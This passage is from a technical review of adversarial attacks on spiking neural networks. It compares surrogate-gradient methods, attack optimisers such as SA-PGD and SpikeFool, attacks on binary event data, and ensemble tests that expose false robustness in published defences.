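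Another group's network is much easier to fool. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* also uses a budget of 2/255 for adversarial training, but its WideResNet-16 drops from 91.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 17.5% after ten steps of PGD. The attack therefore fools it on about 81% of the images it had classified correctly. The architectures differ, and the attack surrogates may too, but 28.2% still seems an unusually low success rate for such a network.

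Adversarial training therefore seems the most promising explanation, although it is unclear why Lun and colleagues' network would adapt so specifically to its training surrogate when Wang and colleagues' networks do not. Batch size is another candidate, because PDSG calculates its width from all the images in a batch. Both groups have released their code, so someone could attack both networks with the two surrogates and record success after 1, 10 and 100 steps. No independent group seems to have published such a replication.

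### How SA-PGD handles unreliable gradients

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step size. This is wasteful when the gradients are unreliable, because a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth without making progress. Each move also changes the membrane potentials from which the attacker computes the next gradient for all the other pixels.

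Wang and colleagues' stable adaptive projected gradient descent (SA-PGD) moves such pixels less. Let $\nabla_k$ be the input gradient at attack step $k$. Operations on it are per-pixel, except for the norm $\|\cdot\|_1$, which sums absolute values over the whole image. Each step has four parts.

1. Normalise the gradient and add it to a decaying sum of earlier ones, the momentum:

$$m_k = \beta_m\,m_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_k}{\|\nabla_k\|_1}.$$

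2. Do the same with the squared gradient, to track how large each pixel's gradients have been regardless of sign:

$$q_k = \beta_q\,q_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_k^2}{\|\nabla_k^2\|_1}.$$

3. Divide the momentum by the square root of $q_k$, multiply by the step size $\eta_k$, and clip the result to the range from $-\eta_k$ to $\eta_k$:

$$t_k = \text{clip}\left(\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{q_k}+\xi}\,\eta_k,\; -\eta_k,\; \eta_k\right).$$

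4. Add $t_k$ to the image and project it back into the permitted range: $x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon(x^k + t_k)$.

The constant $\xi$ only prevents division by zero. The decay factors are $\beta_m = 0.5$ and $\beta_q = 0.8$, and the step size follows Auto-PGD's schedule. The overall size of a surrogate gradient can vary greatly between steps, so without normalisation, one huge gradient could dominate the momentum for several steps.

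As printed, the formulas make the updates very small. They divide by a sum over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the first update is about 2% of the step size if all the gradients are equally large. Clipping would hardly ever have an effect. The code may divide by the average instead. In that case, again with equally large gradients, the updates for a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign and one whose gradient alternates in sign are as follows, in units of the step size.

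| Attack step | Constant sign, before clipping | Constant sign, after clipping | Alternating sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.00 | −0.36 |

PGD would move both pixels by 1 at every step. SA-PGD also moves the pixel with the consistent gradient by 1, but it moves the other pixel by less than half as much, because gradients of opposite sign cancel in the momentum while their squares still add up.

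### Success over 1,000 steps

Wang and colleagues compared SA-PGD with four other optimisers, all using ASSG, at different numbers of steps up to 1,000. SA-PGD had the highest success rate at every step count, while PGD and MI-FGSM (a signed attack with momentum) did notably worse than the rest. At 1,000 steps, success was still rising slightly for all five optimisers, and the loss with ASSG was only beginning to level off. With the other surrogates, the loss levelled off much earlier.

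The remaining attack in the comparison, Adam-PGD, uses the update rule of Adam, a common optimiser for training networks. Its success rate is higher than Auto-PGD's after a few steps but lower after many. Wang and colleagues designed it to isolate the effect of clipping, and they attribute its late decline to updates that move the image too far outside the permitted range. But Adam-PGD also has different decay factors and doesn't normalise the gradients, so clipping may not be the only cause.

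Running 1,000 attack steps is practical for a final evaluation. At the reported speed for ASSG, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 1.7 hours on one A100 GPU.

Longer attacks can also change the ranking of defences. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* proposes threshold guarding optimisation (TGO), which trains membrane potentials to stay away from their thresholds and adds noise to the neurons. It compares TGO with sparsity regularisation (SR) on CIFAR-100, using Auto-PGD with up to 40 steps. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent.

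| Attack steps | Adversarial training | With SR | With TGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.3 | 14.5 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 40 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

TGO's lead over SR shrinks from 4.5 points to 0.3, and from 4.4 points to less than 0.1 with an attack that targets several wrong classes in turn. On the 7-step results alone, TGO would look like the clearly better defence.

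### A better optimiser needs good gradients

Replacing Auto-PGD with SA-PGD raises ASSG's attack success rate on Wang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network by 4.4 points and HART's by 2.3. RGA gains 1.1 points and BPTR gains 0.4, while the training surrogate loses 0.3 and PDSG loses 0.6. The choice of surrogate matters more, since replacing the training surrogate with ASSG under Auto-PGD adds 8.7 points.

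This is plausible given how SA-PGD works. Its momentum can average out errors that change from step to step, but it reinforces the error if a surrogate gives a pixel's gradient the wrong sign every time. ASSG also changes its surrogate during the attack, so it may benefit more from an optimiser that keeps making progress.

With Poisson encoding, which gives the network new random spikes on every run, SA-PGD instead helps the weakest methods most, adding 4.2 points to RGA's success and 3.0 to BPTR's, compared with 2.1 for ASSG. This may be partly because Auto-PGD performs poorly under randomness.

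*Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence of this. Its encoder randomly rounds each pixel up or down to one of the two nearest brightness levels at every time step. With only the levels 0 and 1, this is Poisson encoding. On an adversarially trained VGG-11 with ordinary direct encoding, accuracy is 14.6% after ten steps of Auto-PGD and 17.2% after ten steps of PGD, so Auto-PGD is the stronger attack. With random rounding, PGD is stronger, and accuracy is 34.4% under Auto-PGD and 24.9% under PGD.

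A likely cause is that Auto-PGD reduces its step size when the loss stops rising, and random encodings make the loss fluctuate even when the attack is making progress. An evaluator who relied on Auto-PGD would therefore overestimate how much random encoding helps. Plain PGD also needs more steps, since going from 10 to 50 lowers the accuracy with random rounding from 24.9% to 20.8%.

### Averaging over random encodings

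HART is the strongest attack on Wang and colleagues' Poisson-encoded networks. On CIFAR-10 under SA-PGD, it succeeds on 63.6% of images, compared with 62.8% for ASSG and 60.6% for the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues average over ten encodings at each step (expectation over transformation), so a 50-step attack requires 500 backward passes per image.

The two papers almost agree on Lun and colleagues' Poisson-encoded ResNet-18, which had no adversarial training. Under PGD at 8/255, HART also leads, with 42.3%. PDSG and the training surrogate are nearly level at 40.0% and 39.7%.

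The differences between surrogates are also smaller. In Wang and colleagues' Auto-PGD results for CIFAR-10, the best and worst methods are 20 points apart with direct encoding and 7 with Poisson encoding. Averaging probably contributes to this. A neuron's potential varies from one encoding to the next, so the average includes surrogate values at many different distances from the threshold. If the potential is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and the surrogate is a Gaussian of width $\delta$, the average over many encodings is a Gaussian of width

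$$\sqrt{\delta^2 + s^2},$$

evaluated at the neuron's average distance. With $s = 0.4$, surrogates of width 0.1 and 0.3 act like surrogates of width 0.41 and 0.5. A threefold difference in width shrinks to about 20%. This ignores the other factors in the chain rule, which also vary between encodings, but it shows why the attacker's choice of width may matter less when the input is random.

Averaging over ten encodings still leaves noise in the gradient. If the encodings are independent, it divides the noise's standard deviation by about 3.2. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* averages over only three draws when it attacks its noisy neurons, which divides the standard deviation by about 1.7.

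### Results for other neurons

The next table compares the success rates of SA-PGD on Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained SEW ResNet-19s for CIFAR-10. The networks all use direct encoding and run for four time steps unless the table gives another number.

| Neuron | Clean accuracy | RGA | PDSG | HART | Training surrogate | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 78.7 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | 88.4 |
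| LIF, eight time steps | 79.0 | 60.4 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 79.7 |
| LIF-2 | 79.7 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 82.4 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 77.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 65.2 | 76.5 | 90.5 |
| Parallel spiking neuron | 77.4 | – | 69.3 | 43.4 | 78.6 | 98.6 |

ASSG leads in every row. HART beats the training surrogate on the three networks with leaky neurons but trails it by 11 points with integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no leak. This last result is surprising because HART also did well without a leak on Hao and colleagues' own networks.

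The gap is largest for the parallel spiking neuron. The network still classifies 21.4% of the images correctly when the attack uses the training surrogate, but only 1.4% when it uses ASSG. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 9.4% and 1.2%.

This neuron's potentials may spread over a very different range from those of a LIF neuron. PDSG matches the surrogate to that range but still does worse than the training surrogate, so matching the range isn't enough. ASSG sets a separate sharpness for each time step, which may suit a neuron with a different learned threshold at each step. This network was also trained with an arctangent surrogate instead of a triangle, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to the neuron.

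## Attacks on binary event data

An attacker can change binary event frames only by flipping pixels, which adds or removes events. The surrogate gradient gives a real number for each pixel in each frame, and the attacker must use these numbers to choose which pixels to flip. This adds a second approximation, because the attacker uses a local slope to predict the effect of a flip, which spans the pixel's whole range.

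Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 has a potential of 0.4, and the attacker wants it to fire. It receives input from three dark pixels with weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The triangular surrogate equals 0.4 at this distance from the threshold.

| Flipped pixels | Predicted change in output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 | 0.28 | 1 |
| One of weight 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both of weight 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 |

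The gradient ranks the single pixels correctly, but it hardly separates one that makes the neuron fire from one that has no effect alone.

*Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes most attacks on binary frames as scoring the pixels, selecting some of them, and projecting the result back to valid frames. Some attacks need only the signs of the gradient and the order of its values, while others also depend on its absolute size.

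### Sampling flips from the gradient

*Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that scales the absolute gradients to between 0 and 1 and uses each as the probability of selecting its pixel. A selected pixel changes by +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its gradient. The attack discards impossible changes, such as +1 for a pixel that is already 1. On N-MNIST, an event-camera version of a handwritten-digit dataset, random selection removed more than 96% of the nonzero gradients, which kept the number of flips down.

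Liang and colleagues' surrogate for event data is a rectangle of width 0.5 centered on a threshold of 0.3, so neurons with potentials below 0.05 or above 0.55 pass back no gradient through their spikes. At the first attack step, the entire input gradient was zero for 130 of 500 N-MNIST inputs on a network trained with mean squared error, and for 256 of 500 on one trained with cross-entropy. They added a trigger that flips each pixel with a probability of 5% whenever all the gradients are zero, rather than widen the rectangle and risk gradient mismatch.

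In the tests that Lun and colleagues report in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, an N-MNIST input has 23,120 values (34 × 34 pixels, two polarities and ten frames). At the 5% setting, a single use of the trigger would flip about 1,156 of them. The median successful attack with the spike-compatible gradient (SCG) made 1,162 flips. If the tests used that setting, many of these attacks probably succeeded through one burst of random flips, without help from a gradient.

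On networks trained with cross-entropy, even random flips often left the output unchanged. Liang and colleagues therefore raised the firing threshold of the second-to-last layer while computing the attack, then tested the altered input on the original network. This brought the success rate of untargeted attacks close to 100% on all four of their main datasets. They did not determine how the form of the surrogate affects the attack.

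### SpikeFool and the size of the gradient

*Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021) attributes these vanishing gradients to the choice of surrogate and uses a different one. It describes Liang and colleagues' surrogate as a Dirac function, though it is a rectangle. The paper's attack, SpikeFool, adapts an image attack that looks for the smallest change reaching the boundary between two classes. It treats the network as linear around the current input, calculates where the boundary would then lie, and concentrates the change on few pixels. SpikeFool rounds the result to whole numbers after every iteration and keeps it between 0 and 1.

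If the correct class leads by a margin $m$ and the gradient of that margin is $w$, the shortest step to the linear boundary has length

$$\|r\| = \frac{m}{\|w\|}.$$

In SpikeFool, doubling the gradient halves the step. With a single pixel and a margin of 1, a gradient of 0.8 gives a step of 1.25, which is enough to flip the pixel. A gradient of 4 gives a step of 0.25, which rounds to zero. The height of the surrogate can therefore affect SpikeFool even in a plain stack of layers, where it does not affect the signed steps of FGSM and PGD.

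Close to the boundary, the margin is so small that the step may not push any potential across its threshold. Büchel and colleagues therefore impose a minimum step $\eta$, which raised SpikeFool's success rate on N-MNIST from 12.9%, measured on 100 samples, to over 99%. With this minimum, SpikeFool needed a median of 256 to 272 flips, compared with 865 for SCG, but took 12 to 25 seconds per sample instead of 0.7. It also worked on a physical neuromorphic chip, which misclassified 88% of 777 altered gesture recordings, compared with 93% in simulation.

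### Probabilities in place of bits

An attacker can also give each pixel a probability of being 1 and adjust that probability gradually. At each step, the attacker draws binary frames from the probabilities and runs the network on them. The backward pass treats the random draw as a smooth operation, using the Gumbel-softmax technique. The attack therefore uses a substitute derivative at the input as well as the surrogates inside the network.

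Büchel and colleagues found that this version of PGD succeeded on all the N-MNIST samples they attacked, with a median of 839 flips, about three times as many as SpikeFool needed. A version that rounded a real-valued copy of the input succeeded on 48.6%. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) combines Gumbel-softmax with a cut-off at 0.5 and lowers the spike count of the winning output neuron until another class wins.

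Yao, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks*, assume that the attacker can't access the frames because the software that makes them is part of the vision system. Their attack changes the raw list of events. It can make an event brighter (+1) or darker (−1), or remove it (0), and Gumbel-softmax assigns a probability to each option. Since a recording often has more than 10,000 time stamps, they consider only the positions of events in the original recording and in a recording from the target class. A penalty on the size of the change keeps the altered recording sparse.

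The time window over which a system collects events may also vary. Du, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, sample latencies at random during the attack. They report that their attack succeeds more often than existing methods across latencies on four event datasets.

### The sparse dynamic attack

Lun and colleagues use the surrogate gradient only to draw up a list of candidates, which they then test on the real network. Their sparse dynamic attack (SDA) lowers the loss

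$$L = \max\left(f_y - \max_{i \ne y} f_i,\; 0\right),$$

where $f_y$ is the score of the correct class and $f_i$ the score of any other. The loss reaches zero when the correct class loses its lead. The attack proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the surrogate gradient of $L$ and list the pixels whose flip should lower it. These are dark pixels with a negative gradient and bright pixels with a positive one.
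2. Take the $k$ pixels with the largest absolute gradients, where $k$ is 10 in the first round, 20 in the second, and so on.
3. Flip each of them alone, run the network forwards and record the true change in $L$.
4. Keep every flip that doesn't raise $L$, and repeat from step 1 until the network misclassifies the input.
5. Sort the flips by the size of their recorded effect. Use binary search to find how many of the weakest ones can be undone while the input stays misclassified.

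On CIFAR10-DVS, the attack needs about 12 rounds on average, so it tests 10 + 20 + … + 120 = 780 flips in total. Testing every pixel in all ten frames would take 327,680 forward passes per round.

Step 4 also keeps flips that have no effect on their own. In the example above, both pixels of weight 0.5 pass the test, although the neuron fires only when both are flipped. Step 5 then removes the flips that turn out to be useless. The binary search assumes that once undoing some number of flips restores the correct class, undoing more will not bring the misclassification back. This isn't guaranteed, so the final set of flips may not be the smallest possible.

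When Lun and colleagues fixed $k$ at 10, the attack succeeded on only 12 of 100 CIFAR10-DVS inputs, even with PDSG, their surrogate whose width follows the spread of the membrane potentials. When the list could grow, the attack succeeded on all 100. With $k$ fixed, if all ten candidates fail the test, the input stays the same and the next round produces the same ten candidates. Most of the 88 failures were probably stalls of this kind. In a stall, each of the ten highest-ranked flips raises the loss although the gradient predicts a decrease, while useful pixels lie further down the list.

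An ablation on CIFAR10-DVS adds the parts of the attack one at a time. An attack counts as a success if it fools the network with fewer than 800 flips, but the median also includes attacks that needed 800 or more to fool it.

| Version | Success rate | Median flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ranking only | 69% | 450 |
| With the loss $L$ | 72% | 450 |
| With tested flips | 75% | 389.5 |
| With removal of unneeded flips | 78% | 351.5 |
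| With PDSG | 82% | 303 |

Ranking by gradient already accounts for most of the success. The tests and the removal step mainly reduce the number of flips.

### One surrogate in different searches

Lun and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks with four ways of computing the gradient: the training surrogate, the rate-based RGA and HART, and PDSG. The table gives success rates in percent with fewer than 800 flips, each measured on 100 correctly classified inputs. DVS-Gesture contains event-camera recordings of hand gestures.

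| Dataset | Attack | Training surrogate | RGA | HART | PDSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | SCG | 18 | 15 | 0 | 34 |
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool | 93 | 20 | 46 | 27 |
| N-MNIST | SDA | 93 | 86 | 92 | 99 |
| DVS-Gesture | SCG | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DVS-Gesture | SpikeFool | 16 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| DVS-Gesture | SDA | 38 | 39 | 40 | 52 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | SCG | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | SpikeFool | 70 | 13 | 33 | 8 |
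| CIFAR10-DVS | SDA | 78 | 34 | 57 | 82 |

Lun and colleagues applied Yao and colleagues' attack to the frames, and it scored 0 in every case. It made thousands of flips per input, so these zeros contain no information about the surrogate.

On CIFAR10-DVS, PDSG raises SDA's success rate from 78% to 82%, a difference of four inputs. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.6 points, so this gain could be due to chance. The evidence for PDSG is stronger on N-MNIST with fewer than 200 flips, where SDA's success rate rises from 23% to 63%. SpikeFool's drop from 70% to 8% is far too large to be due to chance.

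PDSG therefore works well with SDA but makes SpikeFool worse on the same network and data. On N-MNIST, it also cuts SDA's running time from 7.5 to 0.95 seconds per sample but raises SpikeFool's from 12.4 to 27.2 seconds.

The size of the gradient may explain this. PDSG's height depends on the spread of the potentials in each channel, and the chain rule multiplies these heights from layer to layer, so the input gradient could be much larger or smaller than with the training surrogate. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant changes the length of every SpikeFool step but has no effect on SDA, since the signs and the ranking stay the same. If the minimum step $\eta$ was the same for all four surrogates, tuning it for PDSG might recover some of the loss. Rescaling the PDSG gradient to the size of the training surrogate's and running SpikeFool again would test this explanation.

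An evaluator would have rejected PDSG after trying it only in SpikeFool, so evaluators have to test the surrogate and the search procedure together.

### What testing the flips can and cannot repair

Testing candidate flips corrects for gradients with the wrong sign or a misleading size, but only at pixels that the gradient has already selected. SDA succeeds on 34% of the CIFAR10-DVS inputs with RGA and 78% with the training surrogate, although both versions test their candidates in the same way.

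RGA and HART average over time, so in their standard form they give a pixel the same gradient in every frame and don't show which frame to change. This is a particular weakness on event data, where the frame can matter a lot. In one CIFAR10-DVS example from Lun and colleagues, all of SDA's flips are in the first two of ten frames. Büchel and colleagues found that SpikeFool also tends to add events at the beginning. They attribute this to their network's non-leaky neurons, which hold early input until it contributes to a later spike.

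The results for networks with different amounts of leak fit this explanation. SDA's median number of flips on CIFAR10-DVS rises from 105.5 for a network without a leak to 402 for the leakiest one ($\tau = 0.25$), where early events fade quickly.

The attack also becomes harder as the number of frames grows. With fewer than 800 flips, SDA fools all 100 inputs when the network uses five frames, but only 13 inputs when it uses twenty. The headline figure of 82% is for ten frames. With more frames, the attack must rank more pixels and the gradient passes back through more time steps, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects from differences between the trained networks.

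As with ordinary images, testing changes one at a time can miss useful combinations. Moving an event to another frame takes two flips, one to remove it and one to add it back. Each flip could raise the loss alone, so SDA would reject both, even if together they would cause a misclassification. Yu and colleagues search for such moves directly. They assign a probability to each possible time shift of each event, run the forward pass on a valid set of moves, and use the probability-weighted average in the backward pass. The event count stays the same, so checking it would not reveal the attack. On DVS-Gesture, the attack succeeds on over 90% of inputs while moving fewer than 2% of the events.

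## False robustness and testing with several surrogates

An attack on a spiking network can fail either because the network has no adversarial examples within the budget or because the surrogate led the attacker away from them. When an attack succeeds, the altered image really does fool the network, because the forward pass is exact. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better surrogate can lower that limit. When Xu and colleagues attacked one HIRE-SNN network with different surrogates, the limit ranged from 73.8% with the worst to 4.1% with the best.

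### Gradient masking

Researchers first encountered false robustness in conventional networks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on making the attacker's gradients useless. They distinguished three causes: operations without a useful derivative, randomness, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. To get past the first, they replaced the operation with a smooth approximation in the backward pass only, as surrogate-gradient attacks on SNNs do.

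In a conventional network, gradient masking usually comes from something the defender has added. An undefended SNN can have all three causes of masking, because every neuron contains a step function, Poisson encoding adds randomness, and running for many time steps lengthens the chain of derivatives.

Evaluators often look for five symptoms of masking:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
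- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- A larger budget doesn't lower the accuracy.
- An unlimited budget leaves many images correctly classified.
- Random noise finds adversarial examples.

Özdenizci and Legenstein write in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* that the studies introducing HIRE-SNN and SNN-RAT relied on these checks alone. The checks can reveal a gradient that carries almost no information, but they can miss one that is wrong for some images. With the training surrogate, SNN-RAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 45.0% under FGSM to 21.2% under seven-step PGD, as expected. When the same seven-step attack uses a range of surrogates, accuracy falls to 13.5%.

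### Nineteen gradients for every image

Özdenizci and Legenstein use that range of surrogates in their ensemble test. They run each attack 19 times per image, changing only the backward pass, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. Sixteen runs use triangular, rectangular and exponential surrogates of different widths and heights. The other three use the straight-through estimator, the rate-based gradient BPTR, and conversion-based approximation. BPTR works better than its published formula would suggest because, as they describe it, the code sets the gradient to zero for neurons that never fire.

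The next table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of three networks when FGSM uses each of these gradients separately with a budget of 8/255. Lower values mean a stronger attack. All three networks are VGG-11s for CIFAR-10. Özdenizci and Legenstein made the two "converted" networks by adversarially training a conventional network, copying its weights into an SNN and fine-tuning the SNN adversarially.

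| Attack gradient | SNN-RAT | Converted, standard adversarial training | Converted, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 90.7 | 92.1 | 91.4 |
| Triangular, half-width 0.25 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| Triangular, half-width 0.5 | 82.2 | 39.3 | 52.1 |
| Triangular, half-width 1 (training surrogate) | 45.0 | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| Triangular, half-width 2 | 39.3 | 74.4 | 82.9 |
| Triangular, half-width 3 | 43.2 | 83.6 | 87.7 |
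| Best of five rectangular | 45.2 | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| Best of six exponential | 36.9 | 51.7 | 67.6 |
| BPTR | 51.5 | 41.3 | 46.7 |
| Conversion-based | 84.3 | 55.4 | 89.4 |
| Straight-through | 90.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| All 19 together | 32.8 | 33.9 | 41.4 |

The best surrogate width for an attack depends on the network. SNN-RAT looks almost invulnerable when the attack uses a narrow triangle, and the converted networks do when the triangle is wide. The firing thresholds probably explain this. SNN-RAT's thresholds are fixed at 1. Those of the converted networks are learned, starting from 0.3 times an initial estimate, and may fall as low as 0.03, so these networks' membrane potentials could lie on a much smaller scale.

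Özdenizci and Legenstein tested exponential surrogates at three steepness values, with heights of 0.3 and 1. The surrogate with height 0.3 gave the stronger attack in all 15 comparisons (three steepness values on five networks), by up to 13.8 points. A VGG-11 has no skip connections, so the height should matter only if the attacker includes the reset path. The results fit the earlier calculation, in which a tall surrogate made the reset path reverse the sign of the gradient.

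Most of the ensemble's gain comes from replacing the training surrogate with a better one. On the TRADES network, the best single gradient is BPTR, which lowers accuracy from 71.5% to 46.7%. Pooling all 19 gradients lowers it by another 5.3 points, because different gradients break different images. On SNN-RAT, the better surrogate lowers accuracy by 8.1 points and pooling lowers it by another 4.1. Chance can't explain the gain from pooling here, because this version of FGSM has no random start and would produce the same image each time it was run with the same surrogate. With a randomly started PGD attack, some of the gain could come from having 19 attempts. Running the training surrogate 19 times from different starting points would separate the effect of more attempts from the effect of different surrogates.

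Under 20-step PGD at the same budget, the ensemble reverses the ranking of SNNs and conventional networks by robust accuracy. The table below again lists robust accuracies in percent. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified examples.

| Dataset | Training of the conventional network | Conventional network | Converted SNN, training surrogate | Converted SNN, ensemble |
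|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | 21.2 | 37.4 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 32.9 | 62.0 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 27.5 | 49.9 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial training | 9.5 | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 10.7 | 13.0 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 14.7 | 14.3 | 8.9 |

The SNN looks more robust than the network it came from in five of the six rows when the attack uses the training surrogate, but it is less robust in all six when the attack uses the ensemble. The ensemble comparison is unequal because the conventional network faces one attack and the SNN faces 19. However, the conventional networks are still more robust when both face a more demanding test. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, leaves the conventional TRADES network for CIFAR-10 at 27.6% accuracy, and a targeted Auto-PGD ensemble leaves its spiking version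 at 16.1%. The conventional network is also more robust in the other five pairs.

In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli and colleagues reuse the ensemble to test SNNs with most of their connections removed. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, a network without 90% of its connections is 15.7% accurate under ten-step PGD with RGA at a budget of 4/255, and 9.2% accurate under the ensemble version of PGD. A single step of FGSM with the ensemble lowers accuracy to 14.7%, so a wider choice of surrogates makes up for nine fewer attack steps.

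### Are SNNs inherently robust?

*Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) reported that SNNs withstand gradient-based attacks better than conventional networks, particularly black-box attacks. It attributed this to Poisson encoding and the neurons' leak.

The claim doesn't hold for undefended networks with direct encoding. The ordinary VGG-11 SNN that Özdenizci and Legenstein trained for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.7%. The FGSM ensemble reduces this to 6.4%, and the 20-step PGD ensemble reduces it to zero. An undefended conventional VGG-11 has an accuracy of 20.4% under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD.

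The benefit of the leak also depends on the attack. When Bu and colleagues and Lun and colleagues attacked with the training surrogate, networks *without* a leak looked harder to fool, which is the opposite of the 2020 result. Better-suited gradients removed most of the difference.

The evidence for Poisson encoding as a defence is stronger. Özdenizci and Legenstein attacked a Poisson-encoded network on TinyImageNet. Its developers had trained it without adversarial examples but with a form of batch normalisation that they said improved robustness. With a budget of 4/255, the network kept 11.9% accuracy under the PGD ensemble, compared with less than 0.1% for an undefended network with direct encoding. An adversarially trained network with direct encoding kept 19.7%. The normalisation may account for part of the benefit. The attack also averaged gradients over only two random encodings, so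 a more thorough attack would probably lower the 11.9%.

The black-box part of the claim has held up best. After 5,000 queries of Square Attack, which searches at random, a converted CIFAR-10 network had 50.2% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for the conventional network it was converted from. For Schmolli and colleagues' network with 90% of its connections removed, the corresponding accuracies are 36.3% and 32.7%, although the SNN has the lower accuracy after 500 and 1,000 queries.

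These results matter if the attacker has no access to the weights, but they are weaker evidence that the SNN has fewer adversarial examples. An SNN's output stays constant until some neuron gains or loses a spike, so a random search may get no feedback from many of its trial changes. Part of the advantage could therefore be another form of masking.

### Switching surrogates within one attack

The ensemble runs each surrogate's attack separately from start to finish. The Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation attack (MDSE) of Xu and colleagues can change surrogates at every step. It takes a trial step with each surrogate $u$ in a set $U$, runs the network on the resulting images, and keeps the surrogate that raises the true loss most. For a signed step of size $\eta$, the rule is

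$$u_k = \arg\max_{u \in U} L\left(f\left(x^k + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla^{(u)}_x L)\right), y\right),$$

where $\nabla^{(u)}_x L$ is the input gradient computed with $u$. The attack can start with one surrogate and continue with another when the first stops helping, so it may find an image that no fixed surrogate would reach. With seven surrogates, each step takes seven backward passes and seven trial runs of the network. The rule is also short-sighted, because the step that raises the loss most now may not lead to the best final image.

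Xu and colleagues designed MDSE to fool several networks with the same image. The attack sums the networks' gradients, with a separate weight for each network and pixel, and adjusts these weights as it proceeds. Adjusting them requires differentiating the signed step, but the sign function's derivative, like the spike function's, is zero almost everywhere. Xu and colleagues therefore use a surrogate gradient here too, replacing the derivative with $\sigma\,\text{sech}^2(\sigma x)$.

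They used pairs of adversarially trained SNNs to measure the benefit of switching. The table gives success rates in percent. An attack counts as successful only if it fools both networks. DM stands for the diffusion-model scheme, FAT for friendly adversarial training and TIC for temporal information concentration.

| Pair | CIFAR-10: one surrogate | CIFAR-10: switching | CIFAR-100: one surrogate | CIFAR-100: switching |
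|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC and HIRE-SNN | 66.4 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 79.3 |
| FAT and HIRE-SNN | 22.6 | 47.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| DM and HIRE-SNN | 21.4 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| DM and FAT | 23.2 | 29.7 | 37.4 | 41.0 |
| FAT and TIC | 23.8 | 27.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| DM and TIC | 22.2 | 25.4 | 35.8 | 38.5 |

Switching surrogates helps every pair, but the two largest gains may be due partly to a poor choice of single surrogate. The single-surrogate attack appears to use the arctangent throughout. PGD fools the HIRE-SNN network for CIFAR-10 on 66.7% of images with the arctangent and on 96.4% with HIRE-SNN's own surrogate. A fixed attack that used HIRE-SNN's surrogate for that network might achieve much of the gain without switching. Without the HIRE-SNN pairs, the gains range from 1.1 to 6.5 points.

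Xu and colleagues also ran each attack with several sets of surrogates and reported the best result, which favours the version with more options. For the DM and FAT pair, success rises from 23.2% with one surrogate to 28.4% with four, dips to 27.6% with five and reaches 29.7% with seven. The dip is small enough to be chance on 1,000 images. Comparing switching with the best fixed surrogate on single networks would show more clearly what it adds.

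### Published defences under stronger attacks

SNN-RAT is the clearest case because Özdenizci and Legenstein attacked the original authors' trained networks and first reproduced the published accuracies. Under seven-step PGD, the ensemble lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.3% to 7.8% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell to 10.1% and 6.0% with twenty steps, and to 7.7% and 4.7% under targeted Auto-PGD.

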